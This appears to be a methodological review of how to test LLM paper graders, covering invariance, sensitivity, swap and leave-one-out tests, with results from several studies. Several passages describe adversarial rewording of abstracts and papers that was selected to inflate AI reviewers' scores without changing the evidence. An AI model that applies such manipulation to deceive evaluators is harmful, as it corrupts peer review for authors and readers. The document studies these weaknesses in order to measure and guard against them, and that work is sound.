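Better screens could compare papers on the same topic from the same journal and year, and use individual expert scores. But those papers may still differ in quality in ways that nobody measured. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to edit the abstract of one paper and score both versions, as several teams have done.

The two versions must describe the same study, with the same methods, numbers, results and limitations. A novelty experiment should change "we test a method" to "we test a groundbreaking method" without adding a reason to believe the method is groundbreaking. The title, headings and length should stay the same, and so should the sentence structure unless the experiment is testing it. If the grader receives the full text, the body must be identical too. People who don't know the scores should check that the edit added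 no evidence.

The model, instructions and number of runs also have to match. A third version should change about as many words without making the claims bolder, because a grader may respond to any rewriting. To find out whether experts share the bias, researchers should give each expert one randomly chosen version of a paper, since anyone who saw two would probably notice the edit.

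## Rewording the summary while the evidence stays the same

In an invariance test, a grader scores two versions of a paper that differ only in the wording of the title and summary. If T is the original title and summary, T′ is the reworded one, and B is the body, S(T′, B) should equal S(T, B). A difference shows that wording can change the score even when the grader has the whole body.

In most of the experiments below, models wrote conference-style reviews, and the overall rating at the end of each review is the score. One point can separate rejection from acceptance on ICLR's ten-point scale, where 5 means marginally below the acceptance threshold and 6 means marginally above it.

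### How to run an invariance test

1. Keep the evidence fixed.
2. Change only the framing.
3. Have people who know the field check that no factual claim has changed.
4. Score both versions several times.
5. Compare the change in the average score with the spread between runs on the unchanged text.

For the last step, let s be the standard deviation of a grader's scores across runs on the same text. If the grader scores each version n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

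s × √(2/n)

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, found standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.28 on a ten-point scale. With a standard deviation of 0.28 and five runs per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions' mean scores is 0.18, so a change in one paper's score has to exceed about 0.35 to be distinguishable from chance. Averaging over many papers makes much smaller changes detectable.

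A small trial shows why this step matters. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, took one paper from WASA 2024, a conference on wireless computing, and added a sentence to its abstract and conclusion that exaggerated its contribution. GPT-4o scored each version five times out of 100:

| Version | Five scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85, 85, 87, 87, 85 | 85.8 |
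| With exaggerated sentence | 85, 92, 92, 85, 88 | 88.4 |

They concluded that exaggerated language influences the model. But two of the five scores for the changed version were no higher than the lowest score for the original. A t-test that allows for the unequal spreads gives a p-value of about 0.18, which means a gap at least this large would appear about 18% of the time even if the sentence had no effect. The trial also fails step 3, because the new sentence added a claim.

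### Why the test needs a copy-edited control

The effect of framing is the reframed version's score minus the score of a copy-edited version that has about as many changes but keeps the original framing.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, provide evidence that rewriting alone can change scores. They had two LLMs reword papers in twelve ways, half meant to make the paper look stronger and half to make it look weaker. Averaged over all twelve, Claude Sonnet 5 scored the reworded papers 0.22 points below the originals, while Qwen 3.5 Flash scored them about 0.1 above. A researcher who tested only bolder wording with Qwen, without a control, would attribute some of the effect of rewriting to the boldness.

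The control also guards against regression to the mean. When a grader gives a paper an unusually low score, bad luck is often part of the reason, and a second score tends to be higher even if nothing has changed. For example, in Li, Wang and colleagues' results, papers that a grader had originally scored from 1 to 3 gained 0.65 points when reworded to be more assertive about novelty and 0.69 when reworded to be more cautious. Papers originally scored from 8 to 10 lost points with both kinds of rewording. Most of the comparisons used one review per version, so luck could easily have affected the first score. Scores at the ends of the scale can also move in only one direction. A copy-edited version would rise or fall for the same reasons, so subtracting its score removes the problem.

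Some researchers produce many rewordings of an abstract and report the one that scored best, which can create a similar illusion. Suppose 20 rewordings have no effect, and the random error in each one's average score has a standard deviation of 0.2. The best of the 20 will still score about 0.37 points higher than the original, on average. Scoring the chosen version again from scratch removes this bias.

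### When only the abstract changes

Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, comes closest to measuring how much a summary affects the score of a full document. The sample was 640 unaccepted manuscripts, 128 from each of five machine learning and language-processing conferences. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 received each paper as a complete PDF, and only the abstract differed between versions.

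Kaneko compared the originals with two kinds of paraphrase. One was a plain paraphrase, which serves as a control, and the other was a paraphrase selected because it scored well. These are the average scores for three of the conferences, with ranges because five different models wrote the selected paraphrases:

| Conference instructions | Scale | Original | Plain paraphrase | Selected paraphrase |
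|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 0–10 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 to 6.4 |
| NeurIPS | 1–6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 to 4.8 |
| AAAI | 1–8 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 to 5.7 |

The selected abstracts raised ICLR scores by 0.6 to 1.8 points compared with the plain paraphrase. Compared with the originals, the gain would have been 1.0 to 2.2 points. The paraphrase control is especially important here because Kaneko included only manuscripts that initially scored less than half of the maximum, which makes regression to the mean likely.

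The paraphrases seem to have mostly kept the meaning of the abstracts. Three doctoral students compared 64 paraphrased abstracts with the originals on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 meant exactly the same meaning. Their average ratings were 1.7 to 1.8 for the selected paraphrases and 1.5 to 1.8 for the plain ones. Some paraphrases of both kinds therefore changed the meaning, but the selected ones were no less faithful than the plain ones.

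Selection luck could still explain part of the gain, but a second comparison helps to rule it out as the whole explanation. When the model used for selection scored the chosen abstracts, the average across conferences rose from 2.7 to between 4.2 and 4.5. When a different model scored them, it rose to between 3.2 and 3.8, so roughly a third to three-fifths of the gain remained.

Kaneko also paraphrased the selected abstracts once more, and part of the gain disappeared. This suggests that the graders were responding partly to particular wording. If the abstracts had scored well only because they conveyed the research better, a faithful paraphrase should have kept most of the gain.

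In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text of their conference papers. Their main sample was 80 rejected papers, half written by humans and half by AI. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini reviewed each version eight times. With the best of three reworded abstracts, ratings rose significantly for about 38% of the papers. False positives could account for at most about 14% of the papers, since each of the three abstracts had a 5% chance of producing one.

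Li, Zhang and colleagues report average gains of 1.31 points for Gemini and 0.88 for GPT-5.4 Mini, but these averages include only the papers whose ratings rose significantly. If the other 62% did not change on average, the gains across all papers would be about 0.5 and 0.3 points.

The experiment also had no copy-edited control and allowed exaggeration in one of the three abstracts, so it fails step 3. Another abstract had to keep the original meaning, but an LLM checked whether it did. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that human experts would score the original and reworded papers about equally, but they did not ask any experts to score them.

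Li, Zhang and colleagues found that ratings changed less for 20 articles from the journal *Nature Communications*. Ratings rose significantly for four of the 20 with Gemini and for one with GPT-5.4 Mini, and one is the number expected by chance at the 5% significance level. They suggest that the effect was weaker because these articles were about twice as long, so the abstract made up only 1.5% of the text. That would be reassuring about the grading of long documents, but the effect may also have been weaker because these were published articles from a selective journal, and 20 is a small sample.

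Thelwall and his co-authors usually give ChatGPT only the title and summary. Their scores may be more affected by framing than the scores in these experiments, because the grader has no body text to offset the wording. Li, Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Du in which changing the title changed the scores that AI reviewers gave to the same abstract.

### When the whole paper changes

In the most systematic of these experiments, Li, Wang and colleagues took 120 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026, 20 from each of six levels of human rating, and removed the authors' names. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then reworded the full papers, and five LLMs reviewed them under standard and strict instructions. Each kind of rewording had two opposite versions, which helps separate the effect of framing from the effect of rewriting itself.

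Here are the average changes from the original for two of the six kinds:

| Rewording | Standard instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive about novelty | +0.13 | +0.24 |
| More cautious about novelty | −0.34 | −0.37 |
| More complex words and sentences | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Simpler words and sentences | 0.00 | +0.01 |

Under the standard instructions, the assertive version scored 0.47 points higher than the cautious version of the same research, mostly because caution lowered the score. How much the paper emphasized its results and how broadly it stated its claims had effects of a similar size. Averaged over both sets of instructions, assertiveness about novelty changed the share of reviews with a rating of 6 or more by 12 percentage points.

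Under the strict instructions, graders had to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average rating of the reworded papers fell from 6.30 to 4.93, but the gap between the assertive and cautious versions grew from 0.47 to 0.61. The instructions therefore made the graders harsher without making them less responsive to how authors described their work.

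Kousha and Thelwall found that ChatGPT's scores rose with the reading difficulty of abstracts, and more steeply than human scores did. But in Li, Wang and colleagues' experiment, making the language harder or easier had almost no effect. The earlier link may therefore come from something else that hard-to-read abstracts share, such as their topic. However, the two studies used different models and inputs, and the experiment covered only machine learning papers.

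The experiment's main weakness is in step 3. The rewriting models were instructed to preserve the findings, and a program checked that items such as citations, equations and code were intact, but the models could edit captions, tables and the interpretation of results. No human checked every claim. Also, "may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "improves accuracy", so some of the cautious versions may have claimed less. A grader that takes claims into account could reasonably respond to that difference, even though the evidence was the same.

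Yang and colleagues used a larger sample and found larger effects. They revised the presentation of more than 500 recent preprints, leaving the experimental data, tables, figures, equations and proofs fixed. The average rating rose by 1.21 points out of 10:

| Grader | Original | Revised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 1.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 1.24 |
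| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 0.91 |

The gain is more than four times the largest spread they found between runs on unchanged text. Like Kaneko, they selected revisions that graders rated highly, so the gain is closer to the most that rewording can do than to the effect of ordinary editing. Reframing a paper's significance and its place in the field had more effect than polishing its prose.

Yang and colleagues also tried Kaneko's abstract-only approach on a subset of the papers, which raised ratings by 0.46 points with Sonnet 4 and 0.27 with Sonnet 4.5. Revising the presentation of the whole paper raised them by 1.53 and 1.02. A test that rewords only the summary can therefore miss most of a grader's sensitivity to wording. The introduction and discussion, though part of the body, also contain the authors' account of their own work.

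When a paper had a concrete gap in its experiments, such as testing on only one dataset, better presentation tended to raise its rating only to about 5.0 to 5.5, just short of acceptance. These graders failed the invariance test, but the evidence still affected their ratings. They behaved more like Grader 2 in the invented sleep trial, which responded to both the adjectives and the dropouts, than like Grader 1.

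### When only the author's institution changes

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, kept the entire text fixed and changed only the author's name and institution. They had GPT-4o-mini assess ten recent articles from *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal, using 40 invented names and four institutions: Harvard, Stanford and two less prestigious public universities in the same states. They asked the model five questions about each combination of article, name and institution, repeating each question 50 times, which produced about 400,000 responses.

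The researchers first had to stop GPT-4o-mini from recognising the ten articles. Even after they removed the authors' names, the model could identify who had written six of them, so the researchers altered the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

The model gave articles from the less prestigious universities quality scores that were 1.0% lower when it acted as an editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as a reviewer, a difference of at most one point on the 100-point scale. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7% to 7.2%. As an editor, the model lowered scores more in the social sciences (1.7%) than in the physical sciences (0.5%).

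This effect is far smaller than the effects of rewording, but it is harder to justify because a university's name cannot make an explanation clearer. An institution's record may be useful when a reader has to take something on trust, but here the evidence was identical. The effect might also be larger for weaker papers. All ten articles had passed review at a selective journal, so few were close to rejection, and Howell and colleagues expect the penalty to persist and perhaps grow among unpublished submissions. However, they tested only one model, and it is an old one.

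Removing names and affiliations before scoring is a simple remedy, and it is easier to enforce for a model than for a human reviewer, who may recognise the authors anyway. But Howell and colleagues' trouble with the six articles shows that removing names may not be enough for well-known work.

### Does clearer writing deserve a higher score?

The usual objection to these experiments is that the reworded papers may be better. Clarity is a legitimate criterion in peer review, and a good abstract helps a reviewer see what the evidence means. If an editor makes a confusing paper easy to follow, its score should rise a little. Li, Wang and colleagues accept this, and so do Yang and colleagues.

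The reply explains some of the changes but not the overall pattern. If clarity were the main cause, simpler language should have helped in Li, Wang and colleagues' experiment, but it made no difference. Clarity also can't easily explain the penalty for caution, because a cautious sentence can be just as clear as a bold one. If anything, a grader that checks claims against evidence should score cautious wording higher when the evidence is weak.

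The separate marks support the same conclusion. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiment, marks for soundness and contribution rose more than marks for presentation, although only the abstract had changed, and rewording an abstract may improve a paper's presentation but not the soundness of its experiments. By their measure, the new abstracts were no more fluent than the originals.

Yang and colleagues describe one case in detail. A grader had criticised a paper for testing its method on only two datasets. When the revised paper described the same two datasets as complementary, the grader listed them as a strength and softened its criticism. Perhaps the datasets were complementary and the original authors had failed to explain it. But the grader accepted the new description instead of judging whether two datasets were enough.

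Yang and colleagues concede that clarification can't be cleanly separated from manipulation. A better account of related work can place a study fairly or exaggerate its novelty, and readers can't tell which from the wording alone. Step 3 therefore needs people who can compare the new framing with the science. Yang and colleagues suggest that graders score soundness from the methods and results before judging the writing, so that clear writing earns credit only in the separate mark for clarity.

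### How do human reviewers respond?

Human reviewers respond to framing too, so it is too strict to expect an LLM's grades to stay exactly the same when the summary is reworded. A fairer test is whether rewording changes the LLM's grades more than it changes experts' grades.

The most direct comparison is in medicine, where *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) tests how LLMs and human experts react to spin, meaning wording that makes a study's results look better than they are. When an abstract contained spin, the experts rated the study's rigour 0.59 points lower and its importance 0.38 points lower, but their interest in reading the full paper was 0.77 points higher. Some of them may have noticed the spin and marked the study down for it. The LLMs were slightly more susceptible to spin than the experts on rigour, and most were more susceptible on importance and interest.

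Institutional prestige also affects human reviewers. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal where hiding authors' identities from reviewers reduced acceptance rates for authors from top-ranked institutions. Their own experiment didn't include human reviewers, so it can't show whether GPT-4o-mini is more or less biased than the reviewers it might replace.

None of the four large rewording experiments, by Kaneko, Yang and the two teams led by Li, had human reviewers score the original and reworded papers. One reason may be the cost. Suppose that reviewers of the same paper disagree with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a shift of δ points. The number of human reviews they need for each version is roughly

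16 × (1.5/δ)²

Detecting a shift of 0.47, the gap between Li, Wang and colleagues' assertive and cautious versions, would take about 160 reviews of each version. Detecting a shift of 0.2 would take about 900. Researchers could spread these reviews over many papers.

### How large a shift is acceptable?

If experts have scored both versions, researchers can subtract the change in the experts' ratings from the change in the grader's. Suppose bolder wording raises the experts' ratings by 0.2 points and the grader's by 0.5. The 0.2 points they have in common may be credit for better communication or a bias that people share with the grader, but using the grader adds another 0.3. If the experts notice the exaggeration and lower their ratings, the difference is larger than the grader's increase.

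Without human scores for comparison, a shift is easier to excuse if it is no larger than the shift from copy-editing and appears mainly in the mark for clarity. On a ten-point scale, a change of 0.1 will rarely affect a decision, but the 0.47-point gap between assertive and cautious wording is about half the distance between a marginal rejection and a marginal acceptance. That is too large to ignore when a grader helps to decide on individual papers, because authors can easily change their wording.

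These figures may not apply to other kinds of document. Kousha and Thelwall warn that most of the evidence comes from conference papers in machine learning and related fields, where authors compete openly over novelty and reviewers use similar forms. None of these experiments tested impact case studies, whose authors write the summaries to persuade assessors. A university that wants to grade case studies with an LLM would have to run its own invariance test, making the summaries plainer or bolder while keeping the benefits and supporting sources the same.

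## Breaking the evidence and seeing whether the score falls

A sensitivity test is the most direct way to find out whether a grader uses a document's body. The tester damages the evidence there, leaves the title and summary unchanged, and checks whether the score falls.

Like an invariance test, it needs a control. Let B′ be the damaged body and B* a copy of the original body with about as many harmless edits. The effect of the damage is

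S(T, B*) − S(T, B′)

averaged over many documents. A clearly positive result means that the grader responds to the evidence. A result near zero is harder to interpret, because the damage may have been too slight for anyone to lower the score.

### Breaking one link in a paper's reasoning

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, ran a large test with this kind of control. They describe a sound paper as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the findings that the authors announce. Their procedure breaks one link at a time:

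1. GPT-4o-mini extracts the chain from a published paper, along with the passages where each part appears.
2. It breaks a link connected to the paper's most important finding. It may weaken a result, add an unsupported claim to a conclusion, or distort a finding, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause.
3. It carries the change through the text so that the paper still reads naturally.
4. A second model, Phi-4, makes harmless versions of the same paper. It switches sentences between active and passive, changes American spelling to British, adds small language errors or alters the layout.
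5. Each reviewing system reviews the original and all the edited versions.
6. The researchers compare how much the reviews change after damaging edits and after harmless ones.

In a paper on whether ChatGPT can assess human personalities, the damaging edit changed a consistency score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807. Another paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy, and the damaging edit added a claim of a 7% gain that no experiment supported. The harmless versions had more edits on average (5.8 against 2.6) and somewhat more changed text, so the amount of editing could not explain a stronger reaction to the damaged versions.

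The final set had 133 papers from AI and language-processing conferences, with 391 damaged versions and 540 with harmless changes. Twelve systems reviewed them. Nine were general models with a reviewing prompt, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. One divided the work among several AI agents, and two used models with extra training on peer reviews.

Dycke and Gurevych measured the overall score, the share of positive statements and the number of comments related to soundness. Each paper had up to seven edited versions, and reviews of the same paper tend to change together, so they used a mixed-effects model, which allows for this:

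change in review = a + b × damaged + u + e

Here "damaged" is 1 for a damaged version and 0 for a harmless one, u is an adjustment for each paper, and e is the remaining noise. If b is zero, damaging edits affect the reviews no more than harmless edits do.

For all twelve systems and all three measures, b did not differ significantly from zero. The smallest p-value for scores was GPT-4.1's, at 0.058 before correcting for testing many systems and 0.38 after.

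To check that their method could detect a good reviewer, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial one. It reworded GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper for each edited version. When the version was damaged, it also added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. They then calculated how well each system separated damaging from harmless edits:

separation = |average effect of damage − average effect of harmless edits| / standard deviation of the harmless effects

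The artificial reviewer's separation averaged 1.70 over the three measures. The best real system, Reviewer2, averaged 0.13, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.08. The formula ignores the direction of the difference, so even these small values may not mean that the systems reviewed the damaged papers more harshly.

### How much this result proves

Three researchers with experience of reading such papers checked 92 edited versions and judged that 90.2% of the edits harmed the paper's soundness. But they often disagreed about individual edits. Their agreement was only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some edits, such as inserting the word "significant", were ambiguous.

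It is less clear that the damage should have lowered the scores. A consistency score of 0.807 is worse than 0.907, but a reviewer might still like the paper. Most of the flaws also affected only a small part of a long paper. Dycke and Gurevych did not ask human experts to review the damaged versions, so nobody knows how far an expert's score would have fallen. They argue that a system unaffected by these edits will also fail on real papers, but real papers can have much larger flaws.

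Some of the edits may also have raised scores. Two of the three kinds of damage can make a paper's claims bolder, and each edit is made everywhere the claim appears, which can include the abstract. Bolder wording alone tends to raise scores, so a grader could have lowered its score for some flaws and raised it for others, with little change on average.

The lack of a significant effect doesn't prove there was none. By a rough calculation that ignores the paper adjustments, a comparison of 391 versions with 540 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.19 standard deviations. A system that reacted to flaws as strongly as the artificial reviewer but noticed only one in ten would have a separation of about 0.17, so the test could easily miss it. A real system's reaction would be even harder to detect because its reviews vary more. After harmless edits, the real systems' reviews shared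 only about 27% to 57% of their points with the review of the original, compared with 96% for the artificial reviewer.

A later study found that some systems do detect a minority of these flaws. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tested several systems on 115 papers from the same dataset and checked whether the reviews listed the planted flaw as a weakness. Three systems built on Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, listed 15% to 21% of the flaws. The paper's own system, also called ProReviewer, listed 27%. It is a much smaller model that selects which section to read next and keeps a log of claims it still has to check.

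### Newer models find many more errors

Dycke and Gurevych tested only models from 2025 or earlier. Three studies from 2026 planted errors in papers and tested newer models.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the body, and each was subtle, clear or blatant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting information that readers need. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight fields, including econometrics and genomics.

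| Study | System | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Skepthical, which runs code and retrieves cited papers | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | GPT-5.5 with a one-sentence request | 61% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same request | 12% |
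| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Litvak | Reviewer3, a commercial service | 30% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5, checking one passage at a time | 72% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 with a single prompt | 60% |

The best models of 2026 find many errors, including errors in reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues report that a model given a single prompt found 36.8% of the faulty reasoning they planted, while a system that checks each passage against a running summary of the paper found 68.4%.

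With the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found five times as many astrophysics errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two small models that other teams had trained on review data found less than 3% of the errors in either field. Models also differ in which errors they miss. In Litvak's study, the systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. For example, one paper was missing its statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged the omission.

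A system can also find more errors by making more criticisms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, and Litvak did not check how many were correct. Zubeldia and colleagues checked reviews of undamaged copies and found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems.

Older models are much weaker at finding errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two downloadable models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, on 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR. Together they found 12.1% of the errors.

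Dycke and Gurevych's conclusion that AI reviewers fail to detect faulty reasoning is therefore out of date for the strongest models. Zubeldia, Litvak and Nguyen's teams counted detected errors but did not measure whether scores fell, so their findings don't test Dycke and Gurevych's result about scores.

### Finding a flaw, recognising it and lowering the score

A score may stay the same because the grader didn't find the relevant passages, because it found them but didn't recognise the problem, or because it recognised the problem but didn't lower the score. Dycke and Gurevych note that their study can't distinguish between the first two causes.

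If the grader's report doesn't mention the flaw, a follow-up question can help explain why. The researcher gives the grader only the relevant passages and asks whether the evidence supports the claim. If the grader now answers correctly, it can recognise the flaw and probably failed to find or compare the passages in the full document. If it still answers wrongly, giving it a better way to search the document won't help.

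Models seem to miss some errors because they don't look for them. When Alharbi added a sentence telling the models to check claims against the results, tables and figures, the share of errors they found rose from 12.1% to 22.2%. Other errors seem to be missed because the models don't recognize them. Fang and colleagues found that ProReviewer often overlooked numbers that didn't match or reasoned wrongly about the direction of cause and effect. It also recorded some errors in its log but left them out of its review.

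The clearest evidence of noticing errors without lowering the score much comes from Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*. They had three Claude models review 60 papers that had appeared after the models' training ended. They changed numbers in the prose so that these contradicted the rest of the paper, deleted the same numbers, or removed the experiments section and every table. The models estimated each paper's percentile among conference submissions, from 0 to 100. The table shows how far the average score fell:

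| Change to the paper | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong number | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Five wrong numbers | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| The same five numbers deleted | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Experiments section and all tables removed | 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 |

When a paper had five wrong numbers, 92% to 98% of the reviews quoted at least one of them. About one in ten reviews of the unchanged papers also quoted one of these numbers, by coincidence. The models had therefore nearly always read at least one of the damaged passages. All three models also gave the damaged papers lower scores, by a small but statistically significant amount.

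Those falls may not have been too small. The correct values could still be found in, or worked out from, the rest of the paper, so an expert might treat the wrong numbers as slips for the authors to fix. Nguyen and Bagci had no human reviewers to settle the question.

When the experiments were removed, Haiku's score did not fall measurably, and even Opus took off only about six points. An expert would hardly give an empirical paper almost the same rank without its experiments, so this is much stronger evidence than any result with one altered number that a score can come from something other than the paper's evidence. Opus lowered its score more as the damage got worse, while Haiku penalised five contradictions more than the removal of all the experiments.

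The same pattern can appear when a grader uses only a small part of the scale. In an earlier trial on a ten-point scale, Haiku and Sonnet gave most papers a 4, with or without their experiments. Nguyen and Bagci then changed the scale and decided in advance to treat a model's scores as informative only if removing the evidence lowered them by at least 10 points. No model met that condition, so under their rule the planned comparison of wrong and deleted numbers was inconclusive.

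Some graders give bad papers nearly the same scores as good ones, so their scores have little room to fall when a paper is damaged. In Alharbi's results, the two models' average scores with text alone were between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group of papers, while human averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. Before damaging any papers, researchers should check that the grader separates papers that experts consider very good from those they consider very bad.

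The Claude models did much better in another trial, where Nguyen and Bagci showed them the original paper and the copy with five wrong numbers side by side. They preferred the original in 88% to 94% of cases. So the models could recognise that the errors made a paper worse, even though the scores they gave each version separately hardly reflected this. But this task is easier than reviewing one paper, because a model that sees both versions can find the differences by comparing them.

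The number of comments in a review may also be a better indicator of a paper's quality than the review's score. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 reviewed pairs of strong and weak conference papers and made more comments on the weaker paper 83% of the time. The researchers chose papers from the extremes, so the comment count is probably less useful for papers of similar quality.

### Retracted papers

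Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes that scientists make. Retracted papers contain real faults, but when Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea had GPT-4o-mini score such papers, its responses never mentioned those faults.

Grading a retracted paper doesn't show whether the fault lowered its score, because there is no version without the fault to compare it with. A score of 3.0 would look high, but the model might have given the paper 3.5 without the fault. Comparing retracted papers with others from the same journal and year would help, though the two groups could differ in other ways.

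Retractions with a published explanation are more useful, because researchers can check whether a review identifies the specific error. Dycke and Gurevych describe two 2025 studies that use this approach, by Zhang and Abernethy and by Son and colleagues. In Zhang and Abernethy's study, GPT-4o-mini found around 40% of the errors. Dycke and Gurevych suspect that this rate is high because finding many of the errors takes knowledge more than reasoning. For example, a model can spot a mistake in a well-known formula by recalling the correct one. Detecting other faults, such as plagiarised figures, requires information from outside the paper.

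Papers with published corrections could provide pairs of nearly identical documents, one of which contains a real error. A researcher would remove the correction notice, restore the original abstract in the corrected version if it had been changed, and then have the LLM score both versions.

### Short answers instead of long papers

If a grader fails on a long paper, it may have lost track of the evidence. This is much less likely with a short answer, so tests on short answers help show whether length alone explains the failure.

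In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote two replies to each of 493 conversations about health. The first reply met a criterion that clinicians had written for judging replies to that conversation, and the second violated it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, then judged both replies. It correctly passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of the pairs.

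Random guessing would get both verdicts right in 25% of pairs, so the judge did only somewhat better than chance. If its errors on the two replies were independent, it judged each one correctly about 61% of the time, because 0.61² is about 0.37.

The researchers also reversed the criterion while keeping the reply the same. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for replies from one model and 32.2% for replies from another, so the judge usually gave the same verdict on opposite criteria. A separate classifier could predict the judge's verdicts better than chance from the criterion alone. This result by itself doesn't suggest a problem, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, but in the reversed pairs, only the criterion changes.

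Some of the pairs may be faulty, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the contrasting replies and the reversed criteria, and the researchers' checks may have missed some that didn't work as intended. The study shows that length is not the only cause of insensitivity, but it doesn't show that strong graders have the same problem, because its judge was far weaker than current models.

The *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a free software tool from the research organisation RAND, tests both sensitivity and invariance. It rewrites an answer so that the verdict should change, and also makes versions with different spacing, wording or length that should leave the verdict unchanged. Both kinds of edit are necessary because a judge that always gives the same verdict passes every invariance test, while one that changes its verdict after any edit looks highly sensitive.

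They tried the tool on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. FORTRESS and HarmBench are two sets of AI answers to potentially dangerous requests, and the judges had to decide whether each answer was acceptable. The table shows how often the four judges gave the expected verdict, on average:

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning reversed | Yes | 50% | 63% |
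| Paraphrased | No | 58% | 72% |
| Made longer | No | 65% | 77% |
| Spacing or indentation changed | No | 73% to 83% | 50% to 62% |

On FORTRESS, the judges did worst when the verdict should have changed, while changes to spacing caused more errors on HarmBench. But each set was based on only ten answers, and a judge that is right on five of ten could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 24% to 76%. The percentages may also include answers a judge would have got wrong without any edit.

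The tool can also test a grader with more than two possible scores. Dev and colleagues took a collection of school essays marked from 1 to 6 and had a model write new essays to match each mark. The judges' scores had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 with the intended marks, so graders can respond strongly when quality varies across the whole scale. However, the model may have made the bad essays worse in style as well as in argument, so a grader could do well by using surface cues.

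### Swapping summaries and bodies

A swap test gives a grader one paper's title and summary with another paper's body. None of the error-planting studies above includes one. Nguyen and Bagci came closest when they kept the abstract but removed the experiments, and with them most of the evidence for the abstract's claims.

The test works best with two papers on the same topic, one strong and one weak. The researcher scores all four combinations, as in this invented example on the REF's four-star scale:

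| | Strong body | Weak body |
|---|---|---|
| Strong summary | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Weak summary | 2.7 | 2.4 |

Three quantities follow from these four scores:

- Effect of the body: ((3.6 + 2.7) − (3.1 + 2.4)) / 2 = 0.4
- Effect of the summary: ((3.6 + 3.1) − (2.7 + 2.4)) / 2 = 0.8
- Penalty for a mismatch: ((3.6 + 2.4) − (3.1 + 2.7)) / 2 = 0.1

This grader gives the summary twice as much weight as the body. More worryingly, it takes off only 0.1 of a star when the summary describes a different study. An expert would notice the mismatch at once and might refuse to score the paper. A careful grader should penalize the mismatch heavily and report that the summary and body don't belong together.

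If the penalty is large, the grader has correctly rejected the swapped papers, so the other two figures are weak evidence of how it treats ordinary ones. The researcher could then try a gentler swap, using two trials of the same treatment, one well designed and one badly designed, and editing the numbers and names so that either summary fits either body. Suitable pairs are hard to find, because the summaries would still have to differ in how strong they make the study look.

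## Tracing a score to passages and checking the stated reasons

A swap test treats the body of a document as one block. To find out which passages affect a score, researchers can delete parts of the document and score what remains. With some models, they can instead examine the internal calculations that lead to the score. The reasons given in the grader's written report may not be the ones that produced the score.

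### Leaving out one section at a time

In a leave-one-out test, a researcher scores the full document, removes one section, scores the document again and records how far the score falls. The researcher puts that section back before removing the next one.

This method misleads when sections repeat each other. If the abstract and the results section both report that an app reduced insomnia, deleting either one leaves the finding in place. The score hardly changes, so both sections look unimportant.

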